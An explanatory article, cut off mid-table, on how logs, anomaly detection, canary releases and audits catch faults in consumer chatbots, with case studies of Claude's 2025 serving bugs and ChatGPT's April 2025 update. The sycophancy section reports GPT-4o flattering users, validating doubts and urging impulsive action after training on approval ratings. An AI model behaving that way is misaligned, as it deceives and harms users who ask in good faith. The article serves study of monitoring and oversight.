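# Anomaly detection, logging and periodic audits as safeguards for consumer AI

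## What logs, anomaly detection and audits are

A company can use logging, anomaly detection and periodic audits to find out whether an AI product it has released is going wrong or being misused. A log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned, along with the versions and settings in use at the time. Anomaly detection flags events or trends in those records that fall outside the usual range. A periodic audit checks the system and its records against stated criteria at set intervals. Companies use these methods on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also use them on companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, and on recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user of a platform sees.

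AI systems still need such checks after they have been tested for release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, when people find new uses for a system and change their behaviour in response to its outputs. One of its examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users led it to post abuse.

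These methods are much older than consumer AI products. Searching logs for unusual behaviour comes from computer security, service targets and alerts come from reliability engineering, and audits come from accounting.

### The entry that one request leaves

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The app sends her message to the company's servers, where software checks her account and picks a machine with spare capacity. The company's system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, goes in front of her message. A classifier, a model trained to recognise a category of content such as threats of violence, scores the text. The chatbot may call a tool, such as a web search, before it answers, and a classifier scores the answer too. Half a minute after reading the answer, the user presses the thumbs-down button.

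Companies differ in what they keep of all this. The entry below is invented, but its fields are ordinary ones.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:26:53 UTC | Place the request before or after a change to the system |
| Account (pseudonymous) | u_7f3a91 | Group one user's requests without seeing a name |
| Model version | chat-4.2, build 0311 | Compare answers from the old and new model |
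| System prompt version | 118 | Separate a change of instructions from a change of model |
| Server | Pool C, machine 0412 | Find a fault that affects only some machines |
| Classifier scores | Violence 0.00, self-harm 0.02 | See why a check did or did not flag the message |
| Tool calls | One web search, succeeded | Trace a wrong answer to a bad search result |
| Result | Answer returned in 3.4 seconds | Count failures and delays |
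| User feedback | Thumbs down after 31 seconds | Look for a rise in complaints |

Some of these fields have been standard advice for decades. NIST (1997), the US standards institute, recommended that an event record include the time of the event, the user ID, the program or command that initiated it, and the result. The version fields matter more for an AI product than for a payroll program, because changing the model, the system prompt or the software that runs them can change the answer to the same question. Without version numbers, an engineer investigating complaints cannot tell which change to suspect. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an industry body's checklist for auditors of AI applications, includes a check that logs are tagged with the deployment version and that each call to a language model is tracked.

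The table leaves out the conversation itself, which is both the best evidence and the most sensitive. O'Reilly's *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, a book chapter by Google engineers, recommends making logs as complete and detailed as possible, but typically without passwords or personally identifying information, which would make the logs worth stealing. A chatbot company cannot follow both recommendations, because complete logs would include private messages such as a user's medical questions. A pseudonymous account number protects her only until she mentions her name in the text. The retention period, meaning how long the company keeps a log before deleting it, is therefore disputed, as the court order to keep ChatGPT's logs showed.

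Logging can also cause faults. According to the same chapter, a small change to a logging library had passed review and every test, but in October 2018 it made YouTube's servers run out of memory and took the site down worldwide for more than an hour.

### Baselines and thresholds

To detect an anomaly, software has to compare the log with what is expected. A baseline is the normal range of some measured quantity. A threshold is the distance from the baseline at which the software raises a flag, which is a signal for a person or another program to act.

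Take an account that sends 40 requests on an average day. The standard deviation, which measures how widely its days scatter around that average, is 12. One day the account sends 130. The distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

(130 − 40) / 12 = 7.5.

Whether 7.5 is high enough to flag depends on the threshold. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultancy's report to a customer that ran several mainframes, set it at 2.58 standard deviations in either direction. For the account above, that means a flag on any day with more than about 71 requests or fewer than about 9. The report puts values beyond 2.58 in the "five percent range", but the correct figure is about 1% if the measurements follow a normal distribution. One harmless account would then get roughly 4 false flags a year rather than 18, and a consumer platform has to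 multiply either number by millions of accounts, a problem central to the Tumbler Ridge case. Real use also has more quiet days and more very busy ones than a normal distribution predicts, so the actual rate of false flags is usually higher than 1%.

Anomaly detection can also use hourly counts instead of daily totals. In another example, James P. Anderson Co. counted each of five users' logons by hour on two days about twenty days apart, squared the difference for each hour and added the squares. The scores were 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a cut-off of, say, 30 would have flagged two of the five users. Two days per user prove little about how well the measure works, but they do show its main weakness. No hour is unusual for someone who normally logs on at all hours of every day, so anomaly detection works best on accounts with regular habits.

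Anomaly detection works worst on accounts with no history. The consultancy's prototype, which ran once a day, applied no statistical test to new users, only fixed limits based on the records of many users. It also dropped any record that hadn't been updated for fifteen days, so a user who came back after a long holiday was treated as new. A company that offers free accounts to the public has to deal with new users every day.

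Anomaly detection can monitor the whole service as well as individual accounts. The useful baselines for detecting a fault in the product itself are the share of answers that get a thumbs-down, the average length of an answer, and the failure rate of tool calls, each broken down by model version and by server.

A flag of this kind doesn't identify the cause of the unusual activity. The account with 130 requests might belong to a student the night before an exam or to a family sharing one login. It might also be running a script that copies the chatbot's answers in bulk, or it might have been stolen. In October 2019, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area caused a surge of Google searches. According to the engineers' chapter from O'Reilly, the pattern of such a surge can look very much like a deliberate attempt to overload a service.

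### Known categories and unknown faults

Anomaly detection works without a description of what to detect, which made it attractive for computer security. In 1987, Dorothy Denning developed the idea into a general model that many later intrusion detection systems adopted. The software keeps a historical profile of each user, compares every new record with the profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports whatever does not fit. The model does not depend on the type of computer, the weakness that an intruder exploits or the kind of intrusion.

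Unlike an anomaly detector, a classifier looks for a category chosen in advance. Someone collects examples of that category and trains a model to tell them from harmless text. The classifier then scores every message and flags those that score above a threshold. It can pick out one threat of violence among forty ordinary requests, even when the account's volume and hours of use haven't changed, but it can't recognise a type of fraud that nobody has yet described.

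Each method catches some cases that the other misses, but some cases escape both. James P. Anderson Co. conceded that no satisfactory statistical method would catch an authorised user who misused the system slightly, such as by printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two records too many. It ranked intruders by how hard they were to detect and put the legitimate user in the middle. The "masquerader", who uses someone else's account, was easier to detect because his activity is added to the owner's. The "clandestine" user, who gains control of the machine and stops it from recording him, was the hardest. To counter this, the consultancy proposed that each major component keep separate records, so that an intruder would have to disable recording in all of them.

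Another weakness of Denning's updating profiles is that the baseline follows dishonest changes of habit as well as honest ones. An account that adds a few requests each week can raise its own average without ever crossing the threshold.

### Accidents and opponents

Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, start with a target for how reliable a service should be, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls a "service level objective". An objective of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about nine hours of downtime a year. When monitoring software detects that the service may miss its target, it alerts an engineer, who often fixes the problem by rolling back to the previous version. To limit the damage from a bad change, many companies first apply it to a small share of traffic, which is called a canary release. Claude's faulty answers of August 2025 are one case for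 judging how much a canary release can catch.

Google's handbook chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four basic measurements for any service: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full capacity. Its definition of failure includes responses that report success but contain the wrong content. Counting error codes misses these responses, so detecting them requires a test that runs through the whole system as a user would. Chatbots usually fail this way. For example, the server may report success and deliver a prompt, fluent answer that gives wrong advice about ibuprofen.

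Reliability engineers and the early security writers disagree about alerts. An exception report of the 1980 kind lists events that seem unusual, whereas Google advises its engineers never to trigger an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except when auditing the security of very narrow parts of a system. It also advises them to avoid software that tries to learn its own thresholds. Google's objection is based on experience with human attention. The team that ran Bigtable, the company's internal storage system, once received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users. The engineers temporarily relaxed the service target, turned off the email alerts, and used the time to repair the underlying faults.

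The disagreement arises because reliability engineers look for accidents, while security engineers look for opponents, who adapt. O'Reilly's *What Is Security Engineering?*, from Ross Anderson's textbook, says that ordinary system engineering skills are not enough because they deal "only with error and mischance rather than malice". Safety and security can conflict in the design of an electronic door lock. If the power fails, safety requires the lock to open so that people can leave, but security requires it to stay shut because a burglar may have cut the power.

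A threshold is less reliable against people than against faults, because people can adapt to it. A broken server returns garbled text at the same rate whether or not engineers measure it, but a person who wants 130 answers a day from a chatbot, and has learned that accounts attract attention at 71, can get 65 from each of two accounts. Attackers also make outages harder to predict. Engineers can estimate how often a whole service will go down partly because they can assume that its components fail independently, as the chapter from O'Reilly explains, and that assumption no longer holds when an attacker strikes several components at once.

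Tools for security and reliability overlap. In 2015 Google's reliability engineers noticed that cryptographic integrity checks, a security technique, were failing on a few blocks of stored data. Faulty computer memory had flipped single bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The engineers recovered all the data by trying every possible flip until the check passed.

### Audits and auditors

Computer-security writers have long called the log an "audit trail" and the analysis of it "auditing". This can be confusing, because the audits that regulators now demand of AI products are more like financial audits. In a financial audit, an outside accountant compares a company's books with a published standard, usually once a year and from a sample of transactions, and signs an opinion on them. The two meanings are related, since the audit trails of 1980 were by-products of software that billed customers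 for computer time.

An audit in the accountants' sense is defined by its criteria, evidence, auditor and interval. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from a test. A test produces an observation, for example that a chatbot refused 94 of 100 dangerous requests. An auditor has to judge whether that observation adequately supports the company's claim, and state how far the conclusion reaches. The paper sets out 44 requirements for such audits, drawn from 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. The practitioners agreed with most of them, which is evidence of what people in the field consider relevant, but nobody has yet measured how well the requirements work in a real audit.

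An audit's result can depend on its criteria. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that auditors with the same data can reach opposite conclusions if nobody has decided beforehand what counts as fair.

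The evidence an auditor can gather depends on their access. Owotogbe and colleagues describe three kinds. Black-box access lets the auditor send questions and read the answers, white-box access lets them inspect the model's internal parameters and computations, and "outside-the-box" access lets them see code, documents, data and the company's own test results. Logs usually fall under the last kind, so an auditor with only a user account won't see them.

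Internal auditors work for the company and have the deepest access, but they report to the people whose decisions they judge. An independent auditor is from outside the company, whether or not the company pays for the audit. In the survey of auditors by Vadlamani and colleagues, trusted third parties typically get partial access and regulators partial or full access, while academic researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users see only a product's outward behaviour.

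The interval between audits is the hardest part to adapt to AI products. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines require an independent assessment at least once a year and further ones after significant changes. A chatbot company may change its model or system prompt many times in a year, and an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors monitor systems continuously, estimating at each moment the risk that a system is violating a stated limit. This requires a limit that can be measured. US employment rules contain one for fairness, the "four-fifths rule", which treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For AI safety, Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers still assume they will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

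Audits also differ in whether they examine a company's procedures or its product. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines mostly cover procedures. To judge how a company releases new features, the auditor asks for recent examples, measurements from canary releases and the results of rollback tests. To judge how it screens a chatbot's answers, the auditor confirms that a documented process exists, that controls are in place and that somebody reviews them regularly. An audit of the product would instead ask the chatbot several hundred questions and count the bad answers.

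A company can pass the first kind of examination with complete paperwork even if its chatbot gives dangerous advice. The second kind would find the advice if the sample were large enough, but it would not show whether the company's own checks would have caught it. Companies can also cheat on the second kind. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected when they were being tested.

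### From the record to the outside check

Six steps have to happen for logs, anomaly detection or audits to protect a user, and a failure can be traced to the step that went wrong.

1. The platform records the event. If the log omits the server, no later analysis can show that one group of servers was at fault.
2. Software measures something that the event would change. A company that tracks only speed and error codes has no figure that a fluent wrong answer would move.
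3. The measurement crosses a threshold and produces a flag. Set too high, the threshold lets the event through; set too low, it buries the event among false alarms.
4. A person, or another automated system, reviews the flag with enough context to tell the exam student from the thief.
5. Someone with the authority to do so acts on the review, by rolling back a change, closing an account or notifying the police.
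6. An outsider, such as an independent auditor, a regulator or a court, checks that the company did what it claims, and looks for events that never produced a flag.

The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault or misuse and its discovery by someone able to act. It builds up over the first four steps. In the 1980 prototype, the software compared records with the baselines once a day, and the exceptions then waited until someone prepared the next report, so an intruder could have finished long before anyone read his name in it.

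A user's complaint can send a bad answer straight to a reviewer even when no measurement has changed, and an outside researcher with a free account can find a fault that the company's software never flagged. Engineers still need the log entry to find out which version and server produced the answer.

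## Claude's faulty answers of August 2025 and the checks that missed them

In early August 2025, users of the chatbot Claude began to complain that its answers were getting worse. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not detect the problem. As the complaints kept growing, the company opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. In reliability engineering, a postmortem is a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes meant to prevent another.

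### Three faults at once

All three faults lay in the infrastructure that carries a user's message to the model and turns the model's calculations into text. The model had not changed. The infrastructure is unusually varied, because Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers reach it through Anthropic directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

| Fault | Began | Models | Ended |
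|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler error in token selection | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

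From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some ordinary short requests to servers that the company was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Those servers answered the short requests badly, and the postmortem does not explain why. At first, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, the middle-sized Claude model, were misrouted. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

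Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that began on the wrong server usually stayed there. Some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. On Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

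The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

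An earlier repair had hidden the compiler error. Before drawing a token, the software has to find the most probable candidates. Some parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers. Probabilities of 0.4006 and 0.4001, for example, round to the same value in Anthropic's 16-bit format but differ in 32 bits. Two parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

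In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause of the earlier bug and took out the workaround. That exposed another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which should have made mistakes only among the least probable ones. When compiled for Google's chips, this method sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The bug also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

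### Normal error rates, worse answers

Anthropic can detect some failures within minutes. According to *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), a notice on Anthropic's public status page, requests to all Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, and the failure rate reached about 10%. At 17:29, the company announced that it was investigating. In August 2025, a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, and the fix came six days after the load-balancing change. The misrouted requests still returned answers, so they did not raise the error count, and a bad answer does not necessarily take longer to generate than a good one.

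Service targets have the same weakness. A target of 99.9% leaves an "error budget" of 0.1%, the share of requests that may fail without breaking the target. If Anthropic had worked to such a target and counted every misrouted request as a failure, the 0.8% misrouted in early August would have been eight times the permitted rate. If it had counted only error codes, those requests would not have used any of the budget.

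Companies count bad answers by running evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks that software can grade as passed or failed. Anthropic ran evaluations regularly, but its engineers found that they had relied too heavily on noisy ones, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong.

### How dilution hides a fault

A severe fault on a few servers barely moves the average for the whole service. The example below uses Anthropic's figures for the shares of misrouted traffic, but the pass rates are invented because Anthropic has not published any for the faulty servers.

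Suppose a test passes 80% of the time on healthy servers and 40% of the time on faulty ones. Engineers compare a group of answers from before the fault with a group from after it. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fault (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, the number of answers needed in each group is about

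n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power.

| What the engineers test | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 80% | 79.68% | about 247,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 80% | 73.6% | about 680 |
| The faulty server pool alone | 80% | 40% | about 20 |

The required sample size depends on the square of the difference between the pass rates, so a fault that looks 125 times smaller in the average takes more than 12,000 times as many answers to detect. This is the argument for monitoring by subgroup, which here means grading a few answers from every server pool rather than many from the service as a whole.

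When monitoring by subgroup, an engineer who tests 50 healthy pools at 5% significance can expect two or three false alarms each time. Dividing the 5% among the 50 pools solves this but raises the requirement to about 43 answers per pool, or some 2,150 in all, which is still less than 1% of 247,000. The engineer also has to choose the right subgroups. Grouping by server pool would concentrate the misrouting, and grouping by chip type would concentrate the corrupted output. Neither would help as much with the compiler error, which appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size.

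Published figures are usually pooled. *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*, a page on OpenAI's status site, notes that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. A customer whose requests all go to one faulty group can be badly affected while such a figure hardly changes.

### Noise, recovery and complaints

Anthropic also found that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one wrong token in a program may correct it and still pass the test. If faulty servers in the example above passed 76% of the time rather than 40%, detecting the fault would take about 1,700 answers per group when testing the faulty pool alone, and about 25 million per group when testing all traffic, with 0.8% of requests reaching faulty servers.

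Comparing a model's scores question by question can reduce the noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a paper from Amazon (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), describes a test that gives a model the same questions before and after a change and looks only at the questions whose score changed. If the change was harmless, scores should move from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In one experiment, the researchers made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, store and process part of its working memory at lower precision. Of 25,282 questions, roughly 2,280 changed score, about 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but a harmless change would produce a split this uneven by chance only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

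The same experiments show why engineers can't treat every changed answer as a fault. Running the model a second time changed 1.3% of the scores, and harmless changes of hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. Kübler and colleagues report that, with about 20,000 questions, their method can detect a drop of 0.3 points, close to the 0.32 points in the diluted example. That result is less secure than the others. Two of their three statistical tests flagged the drop, but any one would have been enough, so the rate of false alarms could in principle be as high as 15%.

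User complaints revealed the faults in August 2025, but complaint rates are a poor baseline because people come to expect more. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a Polish newspaper report, describes a study of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. A company that sees a similar rise in complaints may have a fault or only more demanding users. Comparing complaints between server pools in the same week avoids this problem, since rising expectations should affect every pool alike.

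Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic's privacy controls added to the delay. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic looks for misuse with methods that analyse stored conversations without exposing them to staff, and similar methods may ease the conflict between privacy and debugging. Engineers could have detected the misrouting without reading any conversations, because a log of each request's length and the type of server that received it would have been enough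 to show short requests arriving at long-context servers. Detecting the corrupted output required checking the text, but software can search for Thai characters in answers to English questions without showing the conversation to anyone. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

### What canary releases and rollbacks could do

Anthropic releases changes to small canary groups first, but the faults still got through. Google's *Canarying Releases*, another chapter of its reliability handbook, describes how engineers compare the canary, which has the change, with the control, which doesn't. In the chapter's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so it causes an overall error rate of only 1%. That is hard to see on a graph of the whole service but obvious on a graph with a line for each version. If the two versions'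 error rates differ too much, software can stop the release and restore the old version.

The canary also limits the damage. A 99.9% target allows about nine hours of failure a year. An hour of the faulty version uses up 12 minutes of that if everyone has it, and 36 seconds if only the canary does. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries prevent a quarter of all its incidents. This is the company's own estimate, and the article promotes the software Waze uses.

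A canary can only reveal what the engineers measure. If an evaluation can't distinguish a working server from a broken one, a faulty canary will pass it too. A measure that rewards worse answers can do more harm, as it did with ChatGPT's sycophantic update. Canaries can also miss faults that appear only under particular conditions. Google warns that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. The compiler error appeared only at certain batch sizes, which a lightly used canary might never reach. Google also advises engineers to run one canary at a time, because overlapping ones confuse the comparison. Anthropic made two faulty deployments to its Google chips within about a day of each other, but has not disclosed whether their canaries overlapped.

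Engineers can roll back a change before they understand the fault. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution. Willison's blog post *Anthropic status* (2025) put the length of Opus 4.1's decline at 56.5 hours. In its first public notice, which Willison quoted, Anthropic attributed the decline to a release of its "inference stack", the software that runs the model, and said it had rolled the release back. The dates match those of the corrupted output. If it was the same fault, Anthropic had found and removed it from Opus 4.1 by 28 August but left it in Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

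### The promised changes

Public postmortems let customers and other engineers check a company's explanation. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that the misrouting affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It gave the figures of 16% of requests and 30% of Claude Code users only in the postmortem eight days later.

Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken software, continuous quality tests on the servers that customers use, and tools for investigating users' complaints without sacrificing privacy. The tests on live servers address the misrouting directly, because a test on a separate machine bypasses the routing software.

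InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic was relying more on evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small piece of code for an exact result. His objection was reasonable for the compiler error. The faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a unit test could have compared the faulty output with the correct one without any statistics, as long as it used one of the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

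Outsiders can do some continuous testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 189 commercial model services by requesting a single token from each every hour for more than four months and comparing the returned probabilities with earlier ones. It found 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten providers. The paper estimates that a year of this testing costs $0.14 in tokens, compared with $332 for a method that uses benchmark questions. The method works only where the provider returns the probabilities, and it detects changes without showing whether the answers are worse.

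### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI faced similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its programming tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the Codex team's main product measurements nor its own use of the tool had shown a problem. The engineers then ran evaluations on each type of hardware separately and found that some older machines, which they removed, did slightly worse. They also changed the feedback command to trace complaints to the exact hardware behind the answer, which helped them sort through more than 100 reports a day. One bug made the model change language in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers found no single large fault to explain a steady decline.

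According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside user, Fitch, checks missed at least one fault in Codex. A release of 1 October 2025 changed the settings that Codex passed to the programs it started. The change produced no obvious error messages, and the fault appeared only in public releases and only on some users' machines. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release.

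Anthropic had to publish a second quality postmortem on 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Complaints had been coming in since early March, and by 14 April Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, was covering them for *Fortune*. The company traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, because long thinking made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
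- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had chosen its approach. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in a final answer. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

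The internal checks failed in two of the three cases, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts all three as failures. In the first case, Anthropic's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, and the company accepted this in return for speed. The checks missed the deletion bug, which passed human and automated code review, unit tests and use by staff, partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions. They also missed the problem with the word limit, despite several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 answers per group even when every user has the change.

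The evidence that the 2025 promises worked is therefore mixed. Anthropic immediately confirmed that its model servers were not at fault this time. Continuous testing of those servers should make that possible, but the company did not give it as the reason. The new faults were in the product around the model, and there Anthropic again struggled to tell complaints from normal variation. It has now promised broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable, and wider staff use of the public version.

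One of the most detailed measurements of the decline came from outside the company. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before changing the code towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that the postmortem does not confirm everything in her report, but that the symptoms closely fit the three causes. A company could calculate her measure, the ratio of reading to editing, for every version of its product from a log of tool calls, without grading answers or reading conversations.

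## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and the metrics that approved it

The faults of August 2025 left Anthropic's measurements almost unchanged. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that improved the company's measurements but made the product worse. ChatGPT became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

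### Release and reversal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which takes effect quickly but alters a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announcing on 29 April that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

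*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then tested these on some users, who preferred a version that staff called HH.

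| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between the model and staff who know how OpenAI wants it to behave | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm caused by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
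| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two comparable groups of users during the same period and compares the results. The test resembles a canary release, but it usually shows which version people prefer rather than whether a change breaks something. If users are assigned at random, the test is good at showing that a change caused a difference, but like a canary release, it can only show differences in what the company measures.

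### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

Some testers had a bad feeling about the update, but its evaluations and A/B test results were good. OpenAI released it, giving most weight to the response of users who had tried it. This is generally a reasonable way to decide, because a few experts can be wrong about what millions of people want, and a company that stopped every release that felt slightly off would release very little.

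But OpenAI employed these testers to catch problems that evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so it should have expected them to disagree with the results sometimes. It had no rule for handling these disagreements. In the blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage and considered overruling the testers the company's biggest mistake.

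Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees added that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

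### No baseline for sycophancy

None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

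A sycophancy evaluation can be as simple as asking a model questions with known answers, adding a wrong opinion from the user to each, and counting how often the model agrees with it. OpenAI had no such count for the previous version, so it had no baseline to compare HH with and no threshold for flagging a problem. The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch sycophancy because they mostly simulated people trying to misuse the model, whereas sycophantic answers harm users who ask in good faith.

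The A/B test used a poor baseline. It compared HH with the version already in use, a late-March update that staff called GG, which was also sycophantic. Soon after HH came out, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. If a company compares each update only with the one before, a series of small steps in the wrong direction can all pass. OpenAI still restored GG, because going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

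### Approval as reward and as evidence

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software rates them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

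The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore training the model to win approval and then treating approval as evidence that the training had worked. To see how this can go wrong, suppose 1,000 users each rate one answer. Of these, 900 asked an ordinary question, and 80% of them approve of the answer whichever version of the model wrote it. The other 100 stated something false, such as that antibiotics cure colds, and 90% of them approve if the model agrees with them, compared with only 50% if it corrects them.

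| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false statements | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Thumbs up for ordinary answers | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
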